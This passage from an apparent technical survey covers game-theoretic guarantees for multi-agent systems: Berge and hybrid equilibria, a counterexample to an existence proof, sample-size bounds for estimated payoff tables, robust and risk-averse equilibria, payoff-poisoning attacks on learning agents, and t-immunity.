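For example, in matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails, and agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if they match and loses 1 if they do not. If both mix evenly, neither can change the other's expected payoff of 0, so the even mix is an exact Berge equilibrium. But in any single outcome, one agent has lost 1 and would have won 1 if the other had shown the opposite side. In a second draw, the other agent shows the opposite side half the time, so ψ is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, and ψ(μ, μ) = 1.

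The error is about as large in the three-agent game. The calculation below is new and appears in neither paper. If all three agents mix evenly, the two draws x and z form 64 equally likely pairs. Since no agent affects its own payoff and the total payoff is constant, ψ(x, z) is the largest rise in any agent's payoff from z to x. The payoff table contains each of the six orderings of 0, 1 and 2 once and (1, 1, 1) twice.

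- In 10 pairs the payoffs are the same in both draws, so ψ = 0. Six of these pairs repeat one of the orderings, and four have (1, 1, 1) both times.
- In 12 pairs some agent goes from 0 to 2, so ψ = 2. For each of the six orderings in z, two orderings in x give 2 to the agent that had 0.
- In the other 42 pairs ψ = 1.

The average is (10 × 0 + 42 × 1 + 12 × 2)/64 = 66/64 = 33/32, and the proof requires 0.

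The proof needs the equation only at the saddle point, but it does not hold there. The proposer can keep ψ from exceeding 1 by choosing a profile with payoffs (1, 1, 1), because no payoff exceeds 2. The challenger can secure an average of at least 1 by choosing with equal probability among the six profiles whose payoffs are 0, 1 and 2 in some order. This yields exactly 1 against (1, 1, 1) and (0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2)/6 = 7/6 against any of the six. So the value of the game is 1, while the proof needs it to be at most 0.

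The proof has a second gap. Glicksberg's theorem lets each imaginary player use any distribution over whole profiles, but the proof treats the result as a set of independent mixed strategies. The challenger's even mix of those six profiles is a distribution that three agents randomising independently could not produce, because if each uses both of its actions, the remaining two profiles also have positive probability. The hidden coin in the three-agent game of Bavly and Peretz likewise allows correlated play that independent randomisation cannot produce.

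Averaging each gain first and then taking the largest would not save the argument. It would restore the zero that the original order loses, because every expected gain from an independent mix to itself is 0. But the challenger's payoff would no longer be an expectation, so Glicksberg's theorem would no longer supply the saddle point that the proof also needs.

The argument fails even with two agents. It would imply that every two-agent game has a Berge equilibrium with the highest total payoff of any profile. But the gift game's only Berge equilibrium has a total payoff of 2, and keeping both resources gives a total of 6.

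*Synthesis of equilibrium* came out five years after the counterexample but does not cite it. A brief search found no published reply from its authors. Pykacz and colleagues describe the search for existence conditions for games with more than two players as an open problem in the journal version of the counterexample, *Example of a Finite Game with No Berge Equilibria at All* (2019).

### Nash, Berge and Pareto-maximal at once

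Zhukovskiy and colleagues call a profile with all three properties a hybrid equilibrium. To test for one, they add each agent's gain from changing only its own strategy, uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z), to the list of gains in ψ. With N agents, the list then has 2N + 1 gains, and the proof for pure saddle points still works.

Because a hybrid equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, it always gives each agent at least its maximin value, which avoids the problem that Vaisman found with ordinary Berge equilibria. The joint hunt in the Stag Hunt is a hybrid equilibrium in pure strategies, since it is both a Nash and a Berge equilibrium and has the highest total payoff in the game. Zhukovskiy and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that only "a rather optimistic person" would look for a game that has such an equilibrium.

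Their theorem, however, states that every game with convex, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has a hybrid equilibrium in mixed strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample that doesn't rely on the arguments above. It meets all the theorem's conditions if an agent's pure strategy is its probability of cooperating. But the game's only Nash equilibrium, even with mixing, is mutual defection, which is neither a Berge equilibrium nor Pareto-maximal.

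Examples of this kind were already in print. *Characterization and Detection of ε-Berge Zhukovskii Equilibria* (Gaskó, Suciu and colleagues, 2014) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma to contrast the two concepts, and the pricing game in Zhukovskii's survey with Larbani has the same structure.

The 2023 proof also slips here by showing that μ⁰ is a Nash equilibrium and ν∗ is a Berge equilibrium, then concluding that ν∗ is both. This would be easy to fix if the rest of the proof were sound, because the same inequality would apply to both kinds of gain at ν∗. The paper's theorem on games with uncertain factors relies on the same existence claim, so it fails too.

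Where a hybrid equilibrium does exist, its payoff is still not guaranteed, as the lone stag hunter's payoff of 1 shows.

### Two agents

Every finite game with two agents has a Berge equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. In a Berge equilibrium, agent 2 plays a strategy that maximises u₁ given x₁∗, and agent 1 plays one that maximises u₂ given x₂∗. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the two payoff functions swapped, so a developer can find a Berge equilibrium by solving the swapped game for a Nash equilibrium. Colman and colleagues showed this for pure strategies, and Pykacz and colleagues point out that it extends to mixed ones.

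Harsanyi's game illustrates the method. It has no pure Berge equilibrium. In a mixed one, neither agent can raise the other's expected payoff by changing its own strategy. Left and Right must therefore give the designated agent the same expected payoff, which happens only when it plays its maximin strategy, Top with probability 1/4. Top and Bottom must likewise give the other agent the same expected payoff. If the other agent plays Left with probability q, this means 2 − q = 4q, so q = 2/5. The expected payoffs are 3/2 for the designated agent and 8/5 for the other agent.

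The game's only Nash equilibrium gives the same payoffs, but the designated agent's Nash strategy guarantees it only 0.4, while its Berge strategy guarantees the full 3/2. The "altruistic" concept is therefore safer for the designated agent, at least in this game.

The Berge equilibria of a finite game form a closed and bounded set, so if any exist, one of them has the highest total payoff in the set, and no other Berge equilibrium can Pareto-dominate it. Every finite two-agent game therefore has a Berge–Pareto equilibrium if the definition compares Berge equilibria only with one another. If the definition compares them with all profiles, some games have none. In Harsanyi's game, for example, an even mix of Top and Bottom against Left gives the agents 2 and 2.5, which is better for both than the only Berge equilibrium.

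### Computing Berge equilibria

With more than two agents, the developer has to search for an equilibrium that may not exist. The search is simple for pure strategies. *Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* describes a method by Corley and Kwain, who define an agent's disappointment as the most that the others could still add to its payoff. The last column of the table for the three-agent game shows each agent's disappointment. A pure profile is a Berge equilibrium exactly when every agent's disappointment is 0.

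In a finite game, this way of applying Zhukovskiy's test also takes less computation. A table of ψ has one entry for every pair of profiles. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million profiles, so the table has about 1.1 trillion entries. A developer can compute the disappointments and total payoffs from the million profiles alone. In games with continuous strategies, the convolution is hard to work with because the maximum of several smooth functions need not be smooth or concave. Zhukovskiy and colleagues report that they found no numerical method for computing the convolution's saddle points.

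Equilibria in which every agent mixes over all its actions are rare but valuable, because they guarantee the designated agent its expected equilibrium payoff whatever the others do. This payoff is an average over the others' combinations of actions, with a positive weight on each. The Berge condition requires the average to be at least as high as every term in it, which is possible only if all the terms are equal.

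The same paper gives a three-agent example. If the designated agent plays its first action with probability p, its expected payoffs against the four combinations of the others' actions are 4p + 3, 9 − 8p, 6 − 2p and 6p + 2. All four equal 5, its maximin value, at p = 1/2. Four lines seldom meet at one point, and with ten agents and two actions each, 512 expressions would have to be equal at a single p. The same would have to hold for every other agent, so the paper calls such equilibria the exception. It also gives an algorithm for equilibria in which some agents mix and others do not, but the algorithm has to consider every way of dividing the agents into the two groups, and ten agents can be divided in 1,022 ways.

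### Approximate equilibria

Since exact Berge equilibria may not exist, a developer could accept a profile in which the others can raise no agent's payoff by more than some tolerance δ. Gaskó and colleagues define approximate Berge equilibria in this way. Every finite game has one if δ is large enough, so the usefulness of the approximation depends on how small δ can be. In the game of Pykacz and colleagues, the smallest possible δ is 1, reached at the two profiles with payoffs (1, 1, 1). That is half of the range from the lowest payoff to the highest, so the approximation is poor. Like the exact condition, the approximate one does not limit how much the others could lower an agent's payoff.

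Part of the failed existence proof still gives an approximate result. Suppose the mixed saddle point of ψ has value V and the agents can produce the proposer's strategy by randomising independently. The largest expected gain is at most the expected largest gain, so no agent's expected gain exceeds V, and the proposer's strategy is an approximate Berge equilibrium with δ = V. This bound is exact in the three-agent game but loose in matching pennies, where V is 1 and the even mix is an exact equilibrium.

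An approximate equilibrium can be better for the agents than an exact one. *Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* gives an example with two tennis players and their trainer. In the only pure Berge equilibrium, both players treat tennis as recreation and the trainer takes a fixed salary. All three get 2. If both players work hard and the trainer accepts pay that depends on results, the players get 4 each and the trainer still gets 2. This profile is not an exact Berge equilibrium, because the trainer would get 3 if only one player worked hard, but it is an approximate one with a tolerance of 1.

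Gaskó and colleagues search for approximate equilibria with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of 150 candidate profiles and keeps those that do better in comparisons based on the Berge condition. The algorithm covered the known sets of approximate equilibria well in games with two and three players. The payoffs of whatever it returns still need checking, because a Berge equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another profile would. In one test game, two players each have 10 units and can put any amount into a common pot, which pays each of them 0.4 times its contents. In the Berge equilibrium, both contribute everything and end up with 8 each, but they would have had 10 each if neither had contributed.

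## How estimated payoffs weaken the guarantee

The floors in the earlier examples came from exact payoff tables. A developer's table usually comes from simulations or logs of past encounters, and each entry is an average over a limited number of runs. If no entry is wrong by more than ε, an agent that relies on the table has a worst-case payoff at most 2ε below its true maximin value. But making ε small can take millions of runs, and the bound may not hold if someone has tampered with the data.

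### The price of an error of ε

If the designated agent's estimated payoff û₁ is within ε of its true payoff u₁ at every combination of pure actions, the same bound holds for mixed strategies, because an expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs for pure action combinations. Any strategy's estimated floor is also within ε of its true floor, because changing each number in a set by at most ε changes the minimum by at most ε.

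Let x̂₁ be the strategy with the highest estimated floor, let v̂ be that floor, and let v be the true maximin value. Two inequalities follow:

- floor(x̂₁) ≥ v̂ − ε, because the true floor of x̂₁ is within ε of its estimated floor.
- v̂ ≥ v − ε, because the true maximin strategy has an estimated floor of at least v − ε, and no strategy has a higher estimated floor than x̂₁.

Together they give

floor(x̂₁) ≥ v̂ − ε ≥ v − 2ε.

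Neither bound can be improved in general. Suppose one action always pays 5 and another always pays 4.8, but the table shows 4.9 for both, so ε is 0.1. A developer who picks the second action gets 4.8, which equals both v̂ − ε and v − 2ε.

The developer knows v̂ and ε but not v, so the developer should promise a payoff of v̂ − ε. Only overestimates can break that promise. If the payoffs in the table are too low, the agent may miss a better strategy, but it still gets at least what the developer promised.

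*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) derives both bounds from a general theorem about quantities that change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the payoffs. For a floor, the multiple is 1. The theorem also covers approximate solvers. If the solver stops within α of the highest estimated floor, the agent loses at most 2ε + α.

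### Several criteria, and other agents' payoffs

The same bounds hold for both ways of combining criteria. If each criterion is off by at most ε, so is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. The worst-criterion score is also off by at most ε, because it is the smallest of several margins that each meet that limit. With targets tₖ, the agent's true expected payoff on every criterion k is therefore at least tₖ + v̂ − ε, however many criteria there are. If the developer rescales the criteria to make them comparable, ε must be the largest error after rescaling.

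Some other scores magnify errors. The geometric mean of two criteria worth 0 and 1 is 0. If the developer estimates the first as 0.01, the score becomes 0.1, so its error is ten times the error in the estimate. Cousins and colleagues exclude this kind of mean from their theorem because, near 0, its error can exceed any fixed multiple of the estimation error.

Equilibria depend on every agent's payoffs, so ε must now bound the error in all of them. At a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, no agent can raise its estimated payoff by changing only its own strategy. The estimated payoffs before and after the change are each off by at most ε, so the agent's true gain is at most 2ε. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove this in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. By the same reasoning, at a Berge equilibrium of the estimated game, the other agents can raise an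 agent's true payoff by at most 2ε by changing their strategies.

Zhukovskiy's test also compares total payoffs. With N agents, each estimated total can be off by Nε, so a comparison of two totals can be off by 2Nε. With ten agents, payoffs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.05, this error can reach 1, the whole range of one agent's payoff. Estimation error weakens Pareto-maximality less. If a profile has the highest estimated total, no alternative can raise every agent's true payoff by more than 2ε, because an alternative that did would have a higher estimated total.

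A developer who wants to find every true Nash equilibrium has to search for all 2ε-equilibria of the estimated game. Cousins and colleagues show that this set includes every true equilibrium, but that some of its other profiles may be only 4ε-equilibria of the true game. The argument again extends to Berge equilibrium, so if the estimated game has no Berge equilibrium even with a tolerance of 2ε, the true game has no exact one. In the three-agent game of Pykacz and colleagues, where the smallest possible tolerance is 1, estimates with an error below 1/4 would be enough to show that no exact Berge equilibrium exists.

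### When a tiny error changes the strategy

A 2ε-equilibrium limits how much an agent can gain by deviating, but not how much the designated agent can lose when another agent deviates. In the game below, the other agent slightly prefers R whatever the designated agent does.

| | Other plays L | Other plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Designated agent plays T | 10, 1.00 | −10, 1.01 |
| Designated agent plays B | 1, 1.00 | 1, 1.01 |

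Suppose the developer overestimates the other agent's payoff from L by 0.02. In the estimated game, the other agent prefers L, so in the only equilibrium the designated agent plays T and gets 10. In the real game, the other agent plays R, and the designated agent gets −10. As the theorem implies, the estimated equilibrium is still a 2ε-equilibrium of the real game, because the other agent gains only 0.01 by switching to R.

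B is the maximin strategy, and it still pays 1, since a floor does not depend on the other agent's payoffs.

Errors in the designated agent's own payoffs can change its maximin strategy, but they reduce its guaranteed payoff only slightly. Suppose the table lists B's payoff as 0.98 against L and 1.02 against R. The linear programme then mixes in T to equalise the expected payoffs in the two columns, and the agent plays T about once in 500 encounters. The true guaranteed payoff of that strategy is about 0.978, a loss of 0.022, while the bound allows a loss of up to 0.04.

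Estimation errors can change which strategy looks best unless it is far enough ahead of the alternatives. If the developer considers only pure strategies, and one action's floor exceeds all the others by more than 2ε, the estimates will always identify it. *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game* (2020) proves a similar result for games in which two players take turns. With enough samples, the estimated game has exactly the same equilibrium strategy as the true game. The required number of samples grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the others, so halving the gap requires about four times as much data. A developer who needs only a guaranteed payoff can ignore Δ, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied strategies lowers the guaranteed payoff only slightly.

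### How many runs a table needs

Suppose every payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the developer averages m independent runs for each profile. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one such average differs from the true mean by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2mε²).

The bound needs every entry to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of M averages misses is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is called the union bound. To keep it below δ, the developer needs

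2M exp(−2mε²) ≤ δ, or m ≥ ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²).

Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 action profiles. If the designated agent has three criteria, the table has M = 3,000 entries, but each run measures all three criteria at once. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(120,000)/0.005, or about 2,340 runs per profile and 2.34 million in all. The developer can then promise a combined score of at least v̂ − 0.05 at that confidence level.

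The next table changes one thing at a time, except in the last row, which is a different game.

| Case | Runs per profile | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,340 | 2.34 million |
| All three agents' criteria, as equilibria require | 2,559 | 2.56 million |
| 99.9% confidence instead of 95% | 3,122 | 3.12 million |
| ε = 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 58,477 | 58.5 million |
| Eleven agents with four actions each, one criterion | 3,788 | 15.9 billion |

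Raising the confidence level or adding criteria requires few extra samples because both appear only inside a logarithm. Greater precision requires many more samples, and adding agents requires even more because each agent multiplies the number of profiles.

The number of runs needed also grows with the square of the payoff range. The doorway game's payoffs run from −10 to 4, a range of 14, so estimating an average to the same absolute precision takes 196 times as many runs as it would for payoffs between 0 and 1. A developer who records a catastrophe as a very large negative number therefore needs far more data to estimate the average that precisely.

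Published studies often fall well short of these numbers. Tuyls and colleagues examined a table of nine strategy pairs in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards in which a player can win or lose up to 13. They averaged 100 runs for each entry, but calculate that ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence would require at least 886,000 runs per entry. With 100 runs, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee only that the entries are within about 4.7 of their true values at the same confidence, and the entries range from −6.10 to 1.06.

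They also analysed three versions of AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, using between 63 and 133 games for each pair. One version was a Nash equilibrium strategy in the estimated game. The estimated win rates were accurate to within 0.15 with a probability of at least 78%, so a player could still improve its chance of winning by as much as 0.3 by switching versions. The estimates may be much more accurate than these worst-case bounds guarantee, but a developer can promise only what the bounds guarantee.

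### Getting by with fewer runs

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is the study of games that researchers can observe only through simulations or data. Much of the work is on reducing the number of simulation runs.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible payoffs, which are 0 half the time and 1 half the time and have a variance of 1/4. Cousins and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which takes the actual variance σ² into account. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it is enough to have

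m = 2 ln(2M/δ) × (1/(3ε) + σ²/ε²).

If no payoff in the 1,000-profile example has a variance above 0.01, this reduces the runs needed per profile from 2,340 to 250, but the developer has to know the variance in advance. A version that estimates the variance from the same runs needs about 760 per profile.

Their algorithm, progressive sampling with pruning, samples in rounds and stops running a profile once its payoffs are accurate enough. It works best when a few profiles are much noisier than the rest. For example, if 900 of the 1,000 profiles had a known variance of 0.01 and the other 100 had the maximum variance, the low-variance profiles would need 250 runs each and the others 2,340 each. The total would be 459,000 runs, about a fifth of the original total. In experiments on games from a standard generator with added noise, the algorithm needed fewer simulator runs than all the alternatives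 tested, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on how the variances were distributed.

Some methods that save runs in equilibrium analysis are unsafe for computing a floor. Cousins and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that drops a profile once some agent clearly has a strong incentive to leave it. Such profiles cannot be equilibria, so dropping them is safe when looking for equilibria. But a floor must also cover opponents that harm themselves to harm the designated agent. The algorithm can drop the profiles in which they do this, because those opponents have a strong incentive to act differently.

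Fewer samples may also be enough when payoffs vary together. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hoeffding's bound becomes impractical as games grow. The paper also uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of payoffs can follow random noise. If many payoffs rise and fall together, the family can follow noise less closely than its number of entries suggests. In the paper's tests on synthetic games, the estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted.

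Symmetry can help even more. Tuyls and colleagues give an example with six interchangeable players and three strategies, where the payoffs depend only on how many players use each strategy. The table then needs 28 rows instead of 3⁶ = 729. In the game with ten other agents and four actions each, if the designated agent's payoff depends only on how many of the others take each action, there are 286 cases instead of more than a million, and the total falls from 15.9 billion runs to about 2.5 million. The developer must be sure that the others are interchangeable, because an attacker hidden among them might affect the payoff differently.

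Sometimes data from the outside world is scarce and simulator time is plentiful. In an auction, for example, a developer may have to buy market research to learn what bidders are willing to pay, but can reuse each observation for every profile. The 1,000-profile example would then need 2,340 observations, but it would still need 2.34 million simulator runs.

### Choosing the strategy that looks best

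The strategy with the highest estimated payoff is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Suppose twenty actions all truly pay 0.5 whatever the other agents do, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.59 on average. A developer could subtract 0.082, which would cover any overestimate 95% of the time for one action picked in advance. For the action with the highest of the twenty estimates, it does so only 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%.

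The estimated floor of a fixed strategy has the opposite bias. It tends to be too low, because the minimum over the other agents' actions tends to fall on a payoff that was underestimated. Choosing the strategy with the highest estimated floor pushes the estimate up. Which bias is larger depends on the game, so a developer cannot assume that they cancel out.

Equilibrium analysis has the same problem. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) calls a profile a spurious equilibrium if it is an equilibrium of the estimated game but not of the true one. To illustrate the risk, the survey compares the approximate equilibria found in 100 random games after 100 to 1,000 samples per profile with those found after 10,000.

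The guarantee of v̂ − ε holds even when the same estimates are used to choose the strategy, because the union bound covers every entry in the table at once. Choosing a strategy using one set of runs and testing it on another requires fewer runs. In the 1,000-profile example, the developer would test the chosen strategy against each of the 100 combinations of the others' actions on three criteria, which gives 300 averages. Only overestimates matter, so the factor of 2 in the formula drops out, and each combination needs ln(300/0.05)/0.005, or 1,740 runs. The test takes 174,000 runs, less than a tenth of the number needed for the full table.

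This also works for a mixed strategy if the agent draws a new action in every run. The first set of runs can be small because the test is valid however the developer chose the strategy, though a poorly chosen strategy will have a lower floor. But a developer who dislikes the result and tests a second strategy is selecting again, and must allow for 600 averages instead of 300.

### Building the uncertainty into the game

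Subtracting the same ε from every entry can make the guarantee lower than necessary when some entries are more reliable than others. Suppose one action has an estimated payoff of 5, give or take 2, whatever the other agents do, and another has an estimated payoff of 4.5, give or take 0.1. The second guarantees 4.4, while the first guarantees only 3 despite its higher estimate. A developer can instead replace every entry with its lower limit and solve the usual linear programme. The resulting value is itself a guaranteed payoff and is never below v̂ − ε.

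This is a simple case of robust optimisation, which looks for the choice with the best result under the worst values that uncertain quantities could take. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas applied it to games in 2006. In the version that Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, study, agent i's payoff depends on unknown parameters αᵢ in a known set Wᵢ, and the agent judges each profile by

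ρᵢ(x) = min uᵢ(αᵢ; x), over every αᵢ in Wᵢ.

A robust-optimisation equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with these worst-case payoffs. Crespi and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is also an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without uncertainty. The tolerance equals the extra payoff an agent could get if it were less uncertain.

Like any Nash equilibrium, it assumes that the others play their equilibrium strategies, so a developer who wants a guaranteed minimum payoff has to take the minimum over the others' actions as well as the parameters. Uncertainty can also make equilibrium selection harder. Crespi and colleagues describe two competing firms that have a single, symmetric Nash equilibrium when they know their payoffs, but several equilibria, some of them asymmetric, when they are uncertain about them.

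The guarantee depends on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size. Suppose one action pays 5 + s and another pays 5 − s, where s is unknown but lies between −1 and 1. An even mix of the two actions has an expected payoff of exactly 5, because the errors cancel. If the developer instead replaced each payoff with its lower limit, the promise would be only 4, even though the two payoffs can't both be 4 at once. A developer who knows that two errors have a common cause can use that to promise more.

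Crespi and colleagues concede that this approach can look paranoid, since it treats the parameters as if they were chosen to hurt the agent. Their remedy is to shrink the set towards a single best guess by an adjustable amount. In Loizou's *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015), the agent instead knows some facts about the probability distribution of its payoffs, such as their average, and considers the worst distribution that fits those facts. It then looks at the average payoff in the worst fraction of cases, where the fraction depends on how cautious it is.

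For example, suppose a payoff lies between −10 and 10 and has a mean of 4. An agent that considers all cases counts it as 4. An agent that considers only the worst half counts it as −2, which is the lowest that half can average if the better half averages 10. An agent that considers only the worst 30% counts it as −10, just as it would if it knew only the range.

### Poisoned observations

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the errors come only from random sampling. If someone alters the data, more runs may not correct the resulting error. Suppose an attacker can alter a fraction η of the runs for a profile, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The average for that profile can then shift by up to η, so the developer has to replace ε with ε + η in both bounds.

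The limit has to apply to each profile separately. In the 1,000-profile example, an attacker who alters 1,170 runs changes only 0.05% of the data, but if all those runs belong to one profile, its average can be wrong by 0.5.

Agents that learn while they play are also vulnerable to altered payoff observations. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, ICLR 2025) studies agents that see only the payoffs of the actions they take. They play strongly monotone games, which have a single Nash equilibrium, and use learning algorithms known to converge to it. An attacker who alters the payoffs that one agent observes can make all the agents converge to a different point.

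The attack makes the wrong action look best to the victim but shows the true payoff for that action. Suppose the other agents' behaviour is fixed and the victim's true payoff from choosing x is −(x − 5)², so its best choice is 5. The attacker shows it −(x − 4)² − 1 instead, which is highest at 4. Both formulas give −1 at x = 4, so the attacker needs to alter the victim's observations less and less as the victim settles on 4. The victim's record of its own payoff at 4 is accurate, but it believes that 5 would give −2 when the true payoff is 0.

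Because the alterations shrink, their total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Against the fastest known algorithm in this setting, the total grows at most in proportion to T^(5/6), so the average alteration per round tends to zero, but the damage does not. This is consistent with the ε bounds because they require accurate estimates at every profile, including those the agents rarely visit.

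Yao and colleagues tested the attack in simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms, where each firm chooses how much to produce. Misleading just one firm moved the whole market away from its equilibrium, though the shift was smaller in larger markets. Algorithms that converged faster also took less effort to attack.

Slower learning can be a defence. Yao and colleagues show how to set the learning rate so that the agents still converge to the true equilibrium, provided the developer can limit the total alteration over T rounds to the order of T^ρ, with ρ below 1. But convergence can be extremely slow. With ρ = 5/6, their bound on the squared error falls in proportion to T^(−1/9), so reducing the bound to a tenth takes a billion times as many rounds. With the faster learning rate and no attack, it would take a hundred times as many.

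The results assume that the attacker knows the victim's payoff function and sees each action before altering the observation, and the proof covers only strongly monotone games. A maximin strategy computed from accurate data still guarantees its minimum payoff when the attacker misleads another agent. But if the designated agent's own observations are false, its developer may compute the wrong strategy and overstate the payoff it guarantees.

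### Smoothing the equilibrium

Another response to bad estimates is to use an equilibrium that changes gradually when payoffs change. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which Eric Mazumdar and colleagues introduced in 2025. Unlike agents in the usual model, agents in this equilibrium choose better actions more often but not always, and they give extra weight to bad outcomes.

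In a common version, the agent values a strategy x₁ against the expected play q of the others at

−(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τ u₁(x₁, b))], where b is drawn from q.

When τ is close to 0, this is the ordinary expected payoff. As τ grows, it approaches the lowest payoff among the actions the others might take. Suppose the designated agent in the game with T and B expects the other agent to play L with probability 0.99. T has an expected payoff of 9.8, but with τ = 1 its value is about −5.4, so B, with a value of 1, looks better.

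The formula can also be read as a worst case over the others' behaviour, with a penalty for behaviour that differs from what the agent expects. This gives a limited guarantee. If the others play p instead of q, the agent's expected payoff is at least the value above minus KL(p‖q)/τ, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. If the other agent always plays R, the penalty for T is about 4.6, and the guarantee falls to −10, the lowest payoff T can give. The method therefore protects well against small departures from the expected behaviour, but it gives little protection against a determined adversary unless τ is very large.

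By the continuity result, if two payoff tables differ by at most ε, their equilibrium strategies differ by at most a constant times ε. The constant is smaller when agents are more risk-averse or choose more randomly. Nash equilibrium has no such constant. Gonzales and colleagues give the example of two agents that get 1 each if both choose the first action, α each if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Under standard selection rules, both agents choose the first action when α is just below 1 and the second when it is just above, so an arbitrarily small error in α can reverse both choices.

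The result depends on the equilibrium being unique, which Gonzales and colleagues describe as true by construction. In fact it takes enough randomness or risk aversion. Take their own example with α = 1 and no risk aversion, and let λ measure how precisely agents choose. If both agents play the first action with probability p, an equilibrium must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1))).

This has one solution when λ is at most 2 and three when λ is greater than 2. Sufficiently small risk aversion does not remove the two extra solutions, so agents that choose precisely still have to select an equilibrium, and their selection can switch abruptly from one to another.

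Gonzales and colleagues compared their learning algorithm with a version without risk aversion and an algorithm based on Nash equilibrium in two simulated games. In a Stag Hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, the least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stags and earned a reward of about 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hares and earned about 20. In the second game, Overcooked, two agents share a small kitchen and earn rewards for making and delivering soup.

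To test robustness, the researchers made one partner repeat a fixed action part of the time. When it did so 30% of the time in Overcooked, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their original reward, while Nash-based agents and agents with less or no risk aversion kept less than 40%. In cross-play, where agents trained by different algorithms played together for the first time, moderately risk-averse agents earned about two to three times as much as their Nash-trained partners.

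The retention figures support the method more strongly than the cross-play figures. Both agents in Overcooked get the same reward for a delivery, so any gap between partners must come from the smaller rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. The cross-play result therefore does not establish that the pair delivered more soup. Retention can mislead too, because it compares each agent with its own earlier score. In the Stag Hunt, a pair that keeps all of a score of 20 earns less than a pair that keeps 40% of a score of 60, which is 24.

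According to the paper's appendix, the experiments used a single random seed, with 200 evaluation runs for these tests, so retraining might give different numbers. A higher τ means more risk aversion in the formulas but less in the experiments, which makes it hard to match the experiments to the theory. The tests also used a partner that repeats one action, which is faulty rather than hostile, so they do not measure the agents' worst-case payoffs.

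## Guarantees that assume something about the others

A maximin strategy guarantees the designated agent a minimum payoff whatever the others do. A developer who assumes something about the others can often guarantee a higher payoff. The assumption may concern which of them could misbehave, how many, how often, how much of their own payoff they would give up to do so, or what their aims are. If the assumption is false, the agent is guaranteed only the worst-case payoff of the strategy it plays.

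### A limit on how many agents deviate

People who design computer networks often assume that at most t machines are faulty or hostile, without knowing which ones. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), brought this way of thinking to equilibrium analysis. A strategy profile x∗ is t-immune if, for every group T of at most t agents, every joint strategy x_T of that group, and every agent i outside it,

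uᵢ(x_T, x∗ for everyone else) ≥ uᵢ(x∗).

For the designated agent, t-immunity is the floor condition with a limit on the number of deviators. The two conditions are the same when t equals the number of other agents. In the earlier example with two copies of a file, the designated agent keeps its payoff of 5 after one deletion but not after two, so for that agent the profile is 1-immune but not 2-immune. An agent that leaves copies with t + 1 others keeps its 5 even if t of them delete their copies, but gets 0 if all t + 1 do.

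A related condition, k-resilience, concerns the payoffs of the deviators. For every group C of at most k agents, every joint strategy x_C, and every agent i in the group,

uᵢ(x_C, x∗ for everyone else) ≤ uᵢ(x∗).

Nash equilibrium is k-resilience with k = 1. Resilience removes a motive for deviating, but only immunity limits the harm to the others if an agent deviates anyway. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) illustrates the difference with agents at a bargaining table. Suppose each agent gets 2 if everyone stays, an agent that leaves gets 1, and those who remain after a departure get 0. Because nobody can get more than 2, everyone staying is k-resilient for every k and is also a Berge–Pareto equilibrium. But if even one agent leaves, everyone who stays gets 0. An agent can guarantee itself 1, the maximin value, by leaving.

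Full immunity is often too strong a requirement, so Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, allows a bounded loss. A profile is (t, r)-immune if no group of t deviators can lower anyone else's payoff by more than r, so the designated agent is guaranteed at least u₁(x∗) − r. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) uses a similar condition for games where agents have private information.

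This guarantee can be worse than the maximin value. When the ten agents in the earlier server example split evenly, each has a cost of 5, but t deviators can raise the designated agent's cost to 5 + t by moving to its server. With one deviator, the agent is guaranteed only a cost of at most 6, while choosing a server by coin flip guarantees it an expected cost of at most 5.5 whatever the other nine do.

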